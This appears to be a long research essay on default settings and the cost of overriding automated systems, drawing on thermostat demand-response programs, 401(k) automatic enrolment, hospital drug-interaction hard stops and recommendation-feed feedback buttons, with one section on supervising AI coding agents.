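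The payments were also small. In an ordinary event, people earned C$1 for a 10% cut, C$2 for 30% and C$3 for 50%. Some evening events paid C$3 for a 30% cut and C$6 for 50%, but people didn't cut significantly more during them. A household that matched the automated group's average of 26% would have earned C$1 in either kind of event, so the higher rates gave many people little reason to try harder.

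Opting out was easy. Before an event, automated households could withdraw every device by pressing a button in the app. During the event, they could cancel control of a water heater or car charger in the app or at the controller. For heating, they only had to change the temperature in the app or on the wall thermostat. The opt-out rate was just 4%, counted by device, not household.

About 90% of the opt-outs were people adjusting a thermostat during an event. Some of them may have turned up the heat because they were cold, without thinking about the program. They could feel the effect of the default, and the obvious response also overrode it. People can't feel a delayed car charge, and it may not matter to anyone who doesn't need the car until morning. The overall opt-out rate therefore doesn't show the difference between devices. If half the connected devices had been thermostats, for example,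 the rate would have been about 7% for thermostats and less than 1% for everything else.

Bailey and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that people were willing to let the company manage their devices. Enrollment gives this some support, since 42% of invited households joined the automated program and 48% joined the app program, not a large difference. But more than half of those invited to the automated program never took part, and anyone who hated the idea could say no at that stage, so the 4% describes people who had already agreed to give up some control.

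The two programs with the same equipment also don't clearly show what people wanted, because most people in both did whatever took no action. Most automated households didn't opt out, which suggests they were happy to save electricity, while most app households didn't act to save it, which suggests they weren't, even though the two groups were similar before the experiment. The stakes in a single event were probably too low for many people to have a firm view. If so, the company's choice of default largely decided the result.

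### The Colorado lockout

Customers in the Canadian program could always turn their heating back up, but on August 30, 2022, Xcel locked 22,000 people in Colorado out of their thermostats. These customers had agreed to give up some control of their air conditioning when they joined Colorado AC Rewards, which paid a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year afterwards, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*.

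Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioners. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, told Denver7 that this was the first time in the program's six years that customers couldn't override their thermostats. He stressed that the program was voluntary and said the discomfort was brief and very helpful to everyone else.

The thermostat at the home of Tony Talarico's partner stayed at 78 or 79°F, but some customers complained on social media of indoor temperatures as high as 88°F. These are customers' own accounts, so they don't show how many homes became that hot or whether the lockout was the only cause.

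The case for a lockout rests on harm to other people. When supply runs short, someone who turns down the thermostat gets all the benefit of a cooler house but bears only a tiny part of the risk to the grid. Each override makes little difference, but thousands could contribute to a blackout, which would turn off lifts and medical equipment as well as everyone's air conditioning. A household is better off at 79°F with electricity than without any. Xcel's customers had also been paid to help in this situation, and a reduction that disappears on the hottest day of the year is of little use to a grid operator.

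The strength of this argument depends on how many people would otherwise have overridden the default, because a lockout adds only the savings that overrides would have cancelled. At the 4% override rate in the Canadian experiment, locking the thermostats would have added almost nothing. But if overrides would have cancelled nearly half of the reduction, as in the evidence that Méndez and colleagues cite, a lockout could nearly double the reduction. The higher figure may be more accurate on a day in the 90s, when people most want to override.

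The same heat makes a lockout more dangerous. A house that is only uncomfortable for a healthy adult can harm a baby, an elderly person or someone who is ill, and an energy company usually can't tell who is at home. If people can override the thermostat, those most at risk can protect themselves without explaining their situation to anyone. A lockout stops them along with people who only want to be cooler. It also puts the whole burden on the volunteers, while neighbours who never joined can run their air conditioning as much as they like.

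The customers' consent was also weaker than Romine implied. Some could have signed up as much as six years earlier, and every override since then had worked. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock the thermostat, and that he hadn't signed up to have this much control taken away. One person can also enrol a shared home, so not everyone living there will have agreed to the terms.

Talarico also disputed that a strained power grid was an emergency. He took the word to mean a danger to life or limb, such as a massive wildfire. Xcel was trying to prevent a failure that its customers couldn't see, and it had no way to show them at the thermostat that the danger was serious enough to justify the heat.

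## Workplace savings plans: the price of opting out

Thermostat experiments can't show how much people would give up to avoid the trouble of an override, because a household that puts up with a warm afternoon loses only a few cents' worth of comfort. Retirement savings involve larger sums. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a tax-advantaged retirement account, and add money to what the employee contributes. An employee who stays with the wrong default can lose hundreds of dollars a year.

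In a traditional plan, employees save nothing until they sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up at a set percentage of pay, and they can change the percentage or leave. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a 2001 survey at a large American employer. Of every 100 employees, 68 felt they were saving too little, 24 planned to save more soon, and 3 did. The correction rate among those who felt they were saving too little was about 4%.

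In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that introduced automatic enrolment at 3% of pay. Participation was 49% among employees hired in the year before the change and 86% among those hired in the year after. Any difference in the kinds of people hired in the two years is unlikely to explain a gap of 37 percentage points.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that about three-quarters of participants in plans with automatic enrolment at first kept both the default contribution rate and the default investments. The median employee took more than two years to move away from a default rate of 2% or 3%, although people who chose for themselves saved about 7% on average. Automatic enrolment therefore replaced the default of saving nothing with one that was still wrong for many people.

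### Putting a price on the cost

Economists estimate the cost of opting out from how much money people give up by not opting out. If an employee could gain $600 by filling in a form but leaves it blank, avoiding the form must seem worth at least $600 to them. Estimates made this way have been high. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) put the average cost at around $2,000, and above $3,000 for the 60% of workers who had any cost.

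Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, estimates the cost of opting out at only about $250. In a 2019 draft, Choukhmane says earlier estimates were higher mainly because researchers treated missed tax savings and employer contributions as gone for good. People who start late can save more afterwards and recover much of the money.

A hypothetical employee earns $40,000 and wants to save 3% of it in each of the next two years. The employer adds 50 cents for every dollar saved, on savings of up to 5% of pay, so saving on time would earn $1,200 in employer contributions over the two years. If the employee puts off the form for a year and then saves 6% in the second year, the employer adds $1,000. The delay therefore costs $200 rather than the $600 missed in the first year, so a much smaller amount of trouble is enough to explain it.

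Choukhmane's draft supports this with records from American plans. Within three years, the typical employee without automatic enrolment had caught up with the total contributions of the typical employee who was automatically enrolled. The $250 figure comes from fitting a model of lifetime saving to data on employees hired in the year before and the year after each of 34 plans adopted automatic enrolment. The same model predicted behaviour fairly well in 86 other plans and in Britain.

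The $250 estimate covers everything that keeps people at the default, including the effort of paying attention and working out a better percentage, so filling in the form accounts for only part of it. Part of the estimate may also reflect inattention, as in the Medicare study by Heiss and colleagues.

The model also assigns everyone the same cost, and Choukhmane found that a cost proportional to income didn't fit the data. A fixed $250 is 1% of a $25,000 salary but 0.25% of a $100,000 one. This helps explain why the model predicts that automatic enrolment will raise retirement wealth for the lowest earners but make little difference for most people.

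### Why people stay with the default

An experiment in Afghanistan measured the strength of a default in monetary terms, without using a model of lifetime saving. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees a default contribution rate and an employer match for a new savings account. The experiment involved 949 employees of one of the country's largest private firms, according to the earlier working paper by Callen, Blumenstock and Ghani. Employees whose default contribution was 5% of salary were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute than those whose default was zero. To raise participation as much without changing the default, the firm would have had to add 50 cents for every dollar saved.

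This figure is easier to trust than the American ones because defaults and matches were assigned at random. But it is the cost of changing the participation rate, so it can't be compared directly with Choukhmane's estimate of $250 for a single person's change.

Blumenstock and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why the default mattered, and concluded that the main causes were procrastination and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans. Procrastination here means *present bias*, a tendency to give today's costs and benefits extra weight. Somebody with present bias may sincerely intend to fill in the form next month, then put it off again when next month comes.

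American evidence also points to mental effort. Some employers sent employees who hadn't joined the plan a postcard with a savings rate and an investment mix already filled in, which they only had to sign and post back. Carroll and colleagues report that the postcard and a similar web page raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. Both reduced paperwork as well as mental effort, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

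The evidence against forgetfulness as an explanation is weaker. Carroll and colleagues studied a retirement saving survey sent to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined their company's plan. Among the 123 who answered, and so must have thought about the plan, 3.3% joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of the others. But only four of the people who answered joined, and those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. The result makes it doubtful that a reminder alone would greatly increase participation, though it can't rule out a modest effect.

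People may also take a default as advice. Madrian and Shea found that after the company introduced automatic enrolment, employees it hadn't automatically enrolled moved their investments towards the default fund, but didn't move their savings rates towards the default rate. This makes sense if employees thought their employer knew more than they did about funds, but not about how much they could afford to save.

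Choukhmane tested the related idea that people anchor on the default percentage and choose something close to it. When companies raised a default that was already above zero, participation fell. Anchoring and loss aversion predict the opposite, but a drop is expected if opting out takes a fixed amount of effort. Someone who would rather save nothing might accept 3% but make a phone call to avoid 6%. OECD employees reacted similarly to larger cuts in their heating.

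### How large the effect is, and how long it lasts

Defaults matter well beyond pensions. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. In a choice between two options, that is equivalent to about 63% of people picking an option when it is the default and 37% when it is not.

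The average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) notes that results varied greatly between those studies, with an I² of 98%, which means that almost all of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Some defaults had no effect, or made people less likely to choose the preselected option.

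A default that changes many people's choices may have less effect over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine 401(k) plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. The earlier estimate was 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*.

The effect shrinks largely because people change jobs. Some leave before they have earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions, and many withdraw money from the account when they go. An employee who later empties the account has undone much of the default, perhaps for a good reason such as losing a job, but isn't counted as having opted out.

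Many employees also rejected a second default, which raised their savings rate automatically at set intervals. Only 40% of those with this default accepted the first increase, and more opted out later. Choi and colleagues estimate that this default adds just 0.3% of income to long-run saving. Most people kept the first default, although the employers were the same and the paperwork was similar. Opting out of the second may have seemed worth the trouble because a rising savings rate takes a growing share of each pay cheque.

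Researchers disagree about whether automatic enrolment teaches people to save. In Afghanistan, Blumenstock and colleagues found that employees who had started at 5% were more likely to choose to save after the study ended. Choukhmane found the reverse in Britain, where the government phased in automatic enrolment by employer size between 2012 and 2017. People who moved from a firm with automatic enrolment to one without it were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new firm's plan than people who had never had it. Their contributions were lower by 0.35% of pay.

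The British estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for participation of about 1 to 25 points. Choukhmane also repeated the analysis with seven false start dates before 2012, when there should have been no effect. One of them gave a slightly larger fall in contributions than the real date, though with more uncertainty. The Afghan and British findings could still both be right. The Afghan employees may have learned that a new kind of account worked, while the British ones may have felt they had already saved enough.

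### When to make people choose

An employer can also have no default and make everyone decide. Carroll and colleagues studied a large financial company that did this by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had to state on a form, due within 30 days, whether they wanted to join the 401(k). The company didn't punish anyone who ignored the form, but it came in a packet with legally required forms, and only about 5% of employees failed to return it. The company then switched to a phone line that employees could call whenever they wanted to join.

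After three months, 69% of the employees who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who could call. The second group took 30 months to reach 69%. By then, most of the people who wanted to save were doing so under either system. The switch from paper to phone could account for some of the gap, because the company made it at the same time as it stopped requiring employees to choose.

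This doesn't mean that everyone should always have to choose. Carroll and colleagues built a model to work out when it helps. An employee whose ideal savings rate is *s* and whose default is *d* loses an amount L = κ(s − d)² in every period spent at the default, where κ is a constant. Twice the distance therefore causes four times the loss. Opting out has a cost, *c*, that varies at random because some months are busier than others. The employee acts when the cost falls below a cutoff, *c\**. The expected total loss, φ, is then

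φ = E(c | c < c\*) × P(c < c\*) + (L + φ) × P(c > c\*)

The first part covers acting now. The second covers waiting, which means losing L and facing the same choice again next month. Solving for φ gives

φ = E(c | c < c\*) + L × P(c > c\*) ÷ P(c < c\*)

This is the average cost of acting, plus the monthly loss multiplied by the average number of months of delay.

Employees with present bias count everything after the current month at only a fraction, β, of its value, so their cutoff is β(L + φ). Suppose the cost of opting out is equally likely to be anything from $20 to $180, and the wrong default costs $20 a month:

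| Employee | Average delay | Cost of acting | Lost while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has to choose at once | None | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| No present bias (β = 1) | 1 month | $60 | $20 | $80 |
| Moderate present bias (β = 0.5) | 3 months | $40 | $60 | $100 |
| Strong present bias (β = 0.25) | 6 months | $31 | $120 | $151 |

Employees without present bias do better with a default than with a deadline, because they gain more than they lose by waiting for a quiet month. An employee with strong present bias keeps waiting for an even quieter month and would be $51 better off with a deadline.

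Estimates of opt-out costs may also be too high if they ignore procrastination. In this invented example, the employee with strong present bias acts in one month out of seven. An economist who used the same model but assumed that nobody procrastinates would need costs ranging from $20 to $1,980 to explain such a long delay. The estimated average would be $1,000, ten times the true figure.

A worse default can leave people better off. Someone with moderate present bias who loses $80 a month under the default loses about $132 in total. At $260 a month, the same person opts out immediately, whatever the cost, and loses $100 on average. For people who put things off, slightly bad defaults do the most damage because changing them never seems urgent.

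Carroll and colleagues conclude that a default in the middle of the range works best when people want similar things and don't procrastinate much. If people want very different things but procrastinate only a little, the default should be towards one end, so that those far from it have a strong reason to act quickly. Requiring a choice works best when people procrastinate heavily, or when they procrastinate moderately and have very different needs.

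The argument depends on people knowing better than the planner what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of savings rates but not of investments, where many employees know little and choose badly. They therefore suggest that an employer could ask people how much they want to save but still give them a default fund.

It also assumes that employees' long-term interests are the right standard and that their impatience is a mistake. In Choukhmane's 2019 draft, a policymaker who accepts workers' own impatience and has no special concern for low earners should prefer a plan without automatic enrolment. One who is more patient than the workers, or cares more about the poorest of them, should automatically enrol everyone at close to the rate that earns the full employer contribution.

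### From one decision a year to hundreds a day

Choukhmane's $250 estimate for the trouble of changing a savings rate doesn't carry over to overruling an AI coding agent. An employee might reconsider a savings rate once a year, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in a day. At $250 each, the trouble of overruling 100 actions a day would come to $25,000. A change to a savings rate can also last for years, while overruling one of an agent's actions may affect only that action.

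Checking also takes up a much larger share of the effort for someone supervising an agent than for a saver. The saver has one default to consider, while the supervisor has to look through all the correct actions to find the wrong ones. If each check takes 30 seconds and one action in 50 is wrong, the supervisor spends 25 minutes checking for every error found, and a faster undo button would barely reduce the total time.

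Choukhmane's estimate is so low because savers can catch up later. Whether users of other automated systems can do the same depends on what the system does. Somebody who ignores a few bad film recommendations can watch something better tomorrow, but somebody who delays stopping an agent that is deleting files may have no files left to save. For irreversible actions, the older method of counting the whole loss is more accurate.

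Procrastination probably matters more for settings that govern many actions than for single actions, which are over before anyone can put off dealing with them. A user who is mildly annoyed by an agent every day may keep meaning to change its instructions, much as an employee keeps meaning to raise a savings rate. The loss from each action is small, which is when the model predicts the longest delays.

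Speed could make defaults stronger. In four experiments and a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies, White and colleagues found that defaults helped more when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. If people react to AI systems the same way, quick reviewers will tend to accept whatever the system proposes, even when a minute's thought would have changed their minds. But frequent decisions also give people practice. A saver may not learn for decades whether 3% was enough, while a programmer can often see within minutes whether an agent's change worked.

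Requiring a choice is the hardest idea to apply to agents. The financial company asked its employees one question once, and nearly all of them answered. An agent that asked a hundred questions a day would make people stop and decide a hundred times, often at a bad moment. A required choice makes more sense for a few lasting settings, such as which folders an agent may change.

Employers rarely give each employee a different default savings rate, partly because they worry about the legal consequences of treating people unequally. An AI system can adjust its defaults to each user, which is an advantage because, in the model by Carroll and colleagues, a default works better the less people's wishes vary around it. But a system that learns from overrides would learn little from people who find overriding too much trouble. It could treat their inaction as approval and keep giving them a default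 they don't want.

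## Hospital drug-order alerts: a trial of making overrides hard

Researchers in Philadelphia ran a randomized trial to test what happens when a drug warning is made deliberately hard to override. In a hospital, the clinician has to make the effort to override the software but the patient lives with the result, whereas an employee who stays with the wrong savings rate bears the loss personally.

Many hospital doctors order drugs on a computer. The software checks each order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and interrupts with a warning if it finds a problem. With a *soft stop*, the clinician can dismiss the warning and place the order, usually by clicking a button and sometimes by also giving a reason. A *hard stop* blocks the order. Penn Medicine describes a "nearly hard stop" as a block that clinicians can lift only by certifying, in a deliberately inconvenient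 way, that the patient needs the drugs.

### How often clinicians override warnings

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of warnings about harmful drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Such a wide range probably reflects differences in how reviewers judged the overrides as well as in how carefully clinicians read the warnings.

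At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs over three years, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate. That is about 44 appropriate and 29 inappropriate overrides per 100 warnings. Making every override harder would impede both kinds.

Some warnings are wrong. For *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists checked 647 warnings, nearly all classed as high severity, and judged the content of 17.3% inappropriate. In 28 cases, the software warned about a dangerous build-up of potassium from products that contain very little of it. A warning about combining two drugs can also be correct in general but irrelevant to a patient who has taken both safely for years.

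*Alert fatigue* happens when clinicians see so many warnings, or so many irrelevant ones, that they stop giving them enough attention to make good decisions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss important warnings.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are fatigued. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure fatigue. They argue that fatigued clinicians would dismiss all types of warning at similar rates. They suggest looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes.

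Overrides can instead reflect what a clinician knows about the patient, as with warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers. These warnings appeared when a patient's genes suggested that the body would break the drugs down slowly. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63%. The figures imply acceptance rates of 96% when the patient had no earlier use of such drugs on record and 40% when there was some. Many clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. The override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so these clinicians didn't grow steadily more dismissive of the warnings.

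### The Philadelphia trial

Brian Strom and colleagues published the trial in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely when taken with warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", which made it a better candidate for a hard stop than most interactions.

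The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, to two groups (Strom and Schinnar, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, 2011). One group got the nearly hard stop. The other kept the existing arrangement, in which the order went through without a block and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the bleeding risk. For the second group, the computer recorded when the stop would have appeared.

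The stop appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once. The clinician saw a pop-up message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To get past the stop, the clinician had to either phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems.

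The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug that had triggered the stop within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who triggered the stop, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Stops, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

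Strom and Schinnar describe the first group as 88% less likely to reorder, after adjusting for the type of clinician and for repeated orders by the same person, but that figure is a reduction in odds. The share of cases in which clinicians reordered the drug fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%, which is still a very large effect.

The outcome measure could miss changes that resulted from the pharmacists' phone calls, because a pharmacist may need more than ten minutes to notice an order and reach the doctor. It could also count compliance as failure. The pop-up told clinicians ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, after which the computer would accept the warfarin. Under the researchers' definition, a clinician who did this within ten minutes would have given an undesired response. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 undesired responses in the hard-stop group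 were reorders of warfarin, so this definition could have a large effect on the results.

The measure also treats every abandoned order as a success, including orders for drugs that the patient needed.

### Four delayed treatments

The trial began in August 2006, and the researchers planned to run it for seven months. The university's ethics board had at first been so sure the stop would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the control group. The board eventually allowed the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month.

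They found four patients whose treatment had suffered, probably or definitely because of the stop. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial in February 2007. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists.

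In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston noted that the antibiotic is the best single drug for some serious infections. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, he judged that going without it put these patients at greater risk than the interaction with warfarin did.

If clinicians in the hard-stop group had reordered as often as those in the control group, they would have dropped the drug after about 26 of the 194 stops. They actually dropped it after 111, about 85 more. The stop probably prevented a mistaken override in many of these extra cases. But it also did real harm within six months, leading to delays for 4 of the 52 patients involved.

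These numbers don't show whether the stop did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar point out that finding out would require checking the records of patients who got both drugs to see how many were harmed. They also give no count of delays in the control group, where a phone call could have led a doctor to cancel a drug that the patient needed. The board still had good reason to act, because it knew of four actual delays, while the bleeding that the stop may have prevented was only an estimate.

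### Was the stop or the exception route to blame?

Strom thought other work had probably distracted the clinicians, who then never phoned the pharmacy. If so, the problem was that an unfinished order under the nearly hard stop could leave a patient without a drug, and nobody else had the job of noticing. Under the old arrangement, a distracted doctor's patient got both drugs.

This helps explain why the extra effort didn't reliably separate good overrides from bad ones. It can do so only if doctors weigh the phone call against the patient's need, so that a doctor whose patient urgently needs the drug calls and a doctor with a weak reason doesn't. A doctor who means to phone after seeing the next patient and then forgets hasn't made that judgment.

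The instructions may have contributed to the delays. As Strom and Schinnar quote them, they told clinicians who urgently needed to prescribe the antibiotic to phone the pharmacy, but they told clinicians ordering warfarin only to stop the antibiotic, although some patients need both drugs. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

The quoted instructions also leave out the second way past the stop, which needed no phone call. Clinicians used it only seven times. It might have applied to the critically ill patient who missed preventive treatment, depending on which infection the doctors wanted to prevent.

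A simpler exception route would therefore probably have prevented some of the delays, as Strom suggested, but it might also have let more of the dangerous orders through. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a Shanghai hospital, about 97% of the flagged prescriptions for which physicians entered a reason went ahead. If any plausible reason is enough, a nearly hard stop soon becomes a soft one, except that physicians have to type a reason.

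Another option is for the computer to hold the order and alert a pharmacist, who would then phone the doctor. A distracted doctor wouldn't have to remember to call. This would take up pharmacists' time, and the system would need a rule for what happens if nobody answers. The Shanghai hospital lets some disputed prescriptions through if the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds, which avoids delays but allows errors through when pharmacists are busy.

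The Philadelphia trial can't show how much of the harm came from the exception process, because everyone in the hard-stop group had the same one. A better test would give all clinicians the same hard stop and randomly vary the exception process. Likewise, much of the harm from a thermostat lockout might be prevented by a quick exemption for people at risk from heat.

### Harder and softer stops since then

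The Shanghai hospital used three levels of friction in 2024, when its software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as breaking its rules.

| Level | What the physician had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

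The hospital didn't assign the levels at random, and they may have covered different kinds of error. This matters because physicians dropped 68% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but under 2% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. A physician can easily correct a dose, but an alert about the diagnosis challenges their judgement.

A change to one rule shows how much the mix of warnings affects how often physicians heed them. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosing rule for children using a nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. The share of all flagged prescriptions that physicians dropped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. It rose because the software was catching a common error that physicians were willing to fix, not because they had become more compliant in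 general.

In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that warnings improved prescribing in 58. Warnings improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 studies without randomization but only 8 of the 13 randomized trials, which suggests that weaker methods made warnings look more effective. Few of the studies measured patients' health. In one that did, a randomized trial in Dutch intensive care by Bakker and colleagues, warnings reduced dangerous drug combinations and patients spent less time in intensive care.

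*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) looked only at interaction warnings, in eight studies with 43,413 patients. The warnings roughly doubled the odds of the intended change in prescribing. The odds of a patient suffering the interaction fell by 14%, but the confidence interval runs from a 44% fall to a 34% rise. Warnings might therefore prevent a useful amount of harm or none, and we can't find out which by counting changed orders.

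Hard stops may work best when they are rare. One study, in a review reported by TechTarget, attributed clinicians' acceptance of hard stops to their rarity. Strom recommended them only where there is no alternative, such as when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Hardly any patient needs an exception in such cases.

### Showing fewer warnings

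Hospitals can also leave overrides easy and remove the warnings that clinicians have good reason to ignore. This saves time but may not make clinicians much more attentive to the remaining warnings. After one prescribing system stopped showing interaction warnings of intermediate severity, clinicians accepted the advice in 7.4% of orders with warnings, up from 5.3%. Acceptance may have stayed low because clinicians kept the habit of dismissing warnings, or because many of the remaining warnings were also unhelpful.

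A more selective approach uses machine learning to predict which warnings each prescriber is likely to dismiss, and hides those warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that studies at single sites have found this feasible. The danger is that the software can't distinguish a considered override from a careless one, so a doctor who dismisses every warning unread would see fewer and fewer of them, although that doctor's patients may need them most. Training the software on pharmacists' judgements of which overrides were appropriate would reduce this problem, but pharmacists would have to review a lot of overrides.

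Other systems use machine learning to produce the warnings, for example by predicting which patients are likely to deteriorate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) notes that clinicians' responses also depend on the model's uncertainty, how much they trust the model, and who is accountable. A doctor can check a warning about warfarin by looking at the patient's drug list. If a model only flags a patient as high-risk, the doctor may not know what to check, so a careful override takes more work even if the override button is just as easy to press.

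## Recommendation feeds: controls that do little or do not last

A doctor who overrides a drug warning can see that the order went through, but someone who presses one button to tell YouTube to stop showing a kind of video has to watch the feed for days to find out whether it worked.

By default, a recommendation feed ranks videos or posts by how likely each person is to engage with them, for example by watching to the end or leaving a comment. It predicts this from *explicit signals*, such as likes, and *implicit signals*, such as how long somebody watched.

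People can reject recommendations with buttons such as "not interested", "dislike" and "don't recommend channel". On some platforms they can also switch to a feed that isn't based on *profiling*, which means using data about a person to predict what will interest them. A feed without profiling might show the newest posts first.

### Rejecting videos on YouTube

In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published *Does this button work?*, an early large test of these buttons. The study's 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. The button sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals in four of the groups and nothing in the control group.

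The researchers then compared each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. They called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs of videos.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented, compared with no signal |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
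| Not interested | 11% |

Bad recommendations were fairly rare even without a signal, at about 2.3% of the pairs in the control group, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. If the percentages in the table applied to all recommendations, someone who rejected a video would see about 23 similar ones in every 1,000 recommendations with no signal, 20 after "not interested" and 13 after "don't recommend channel". These figures are rough because the table covers only pairs that Mozilla had picked out as likely to be similar.

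YouTube criticised the study. In a statement reported by 9to5Google, a spokesperson said YouTube's controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers. By that standard, some of the bad recommendations weren't errors. For example, one volunteer rejected a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau and later got another clip from the same presenter on a different subject. It's unclear whether the volunteer wanted to avoid that clip too.

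This defence doesn't apply to "don't recommend channel", because users who click it specify exactly what YouTube should remove. The rejected channel supplied about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% after people used the button, so the button usually worked, but not always. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some people had gone back to watch the channel, though it doubted that this explained every repeat recommendation.

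Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a much better result for "not interested", using data from August 2022. Their simulated users watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the American political right, then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Pressing "not interested" repeatedly removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. No method significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations beside a video.

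Mozilla's volunteers chose which videos to reject and could keep watching similar ones, so the 11% is closer to the button's effect in ordinary use. The simulated users in the other study pressed the button whenever they found the topic on the home page and watched nothing in between, so the 88% is closer to what the button can do for a perfectly consistent person.

Many people never press "not interested". Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% didn't know the button existed. Of those who knew, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of the whole sample. People who knew about the buttons thought "don't recommend channel" worked better, but the opposite was true in the simulation.

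### Cloned accounts on TikTok

In a more recent study, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's mobile app. They trained an account to favour cooking by watching cooking videos, copied its viewing history to new accounts, and made the copies behave differently over the next 200 videos.

| What the copy did with cooking videos | Share of its feed about cooking |
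|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button cut cooking videos by 84%, to a level not significantly different from that of an account with no history. It also took little work, only about 10 presses in 200 videos (4.75%). But users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button.

The researchers repeated the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs and about as well in the other five.

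They then made some accounts start watching the rejected topic again. They counted a relapse if the topic became significantly more common than on an account that kept rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of the 15 runs where the account had skipped the videos, and in 5 of the 15 where it had pressed "Not Interested".

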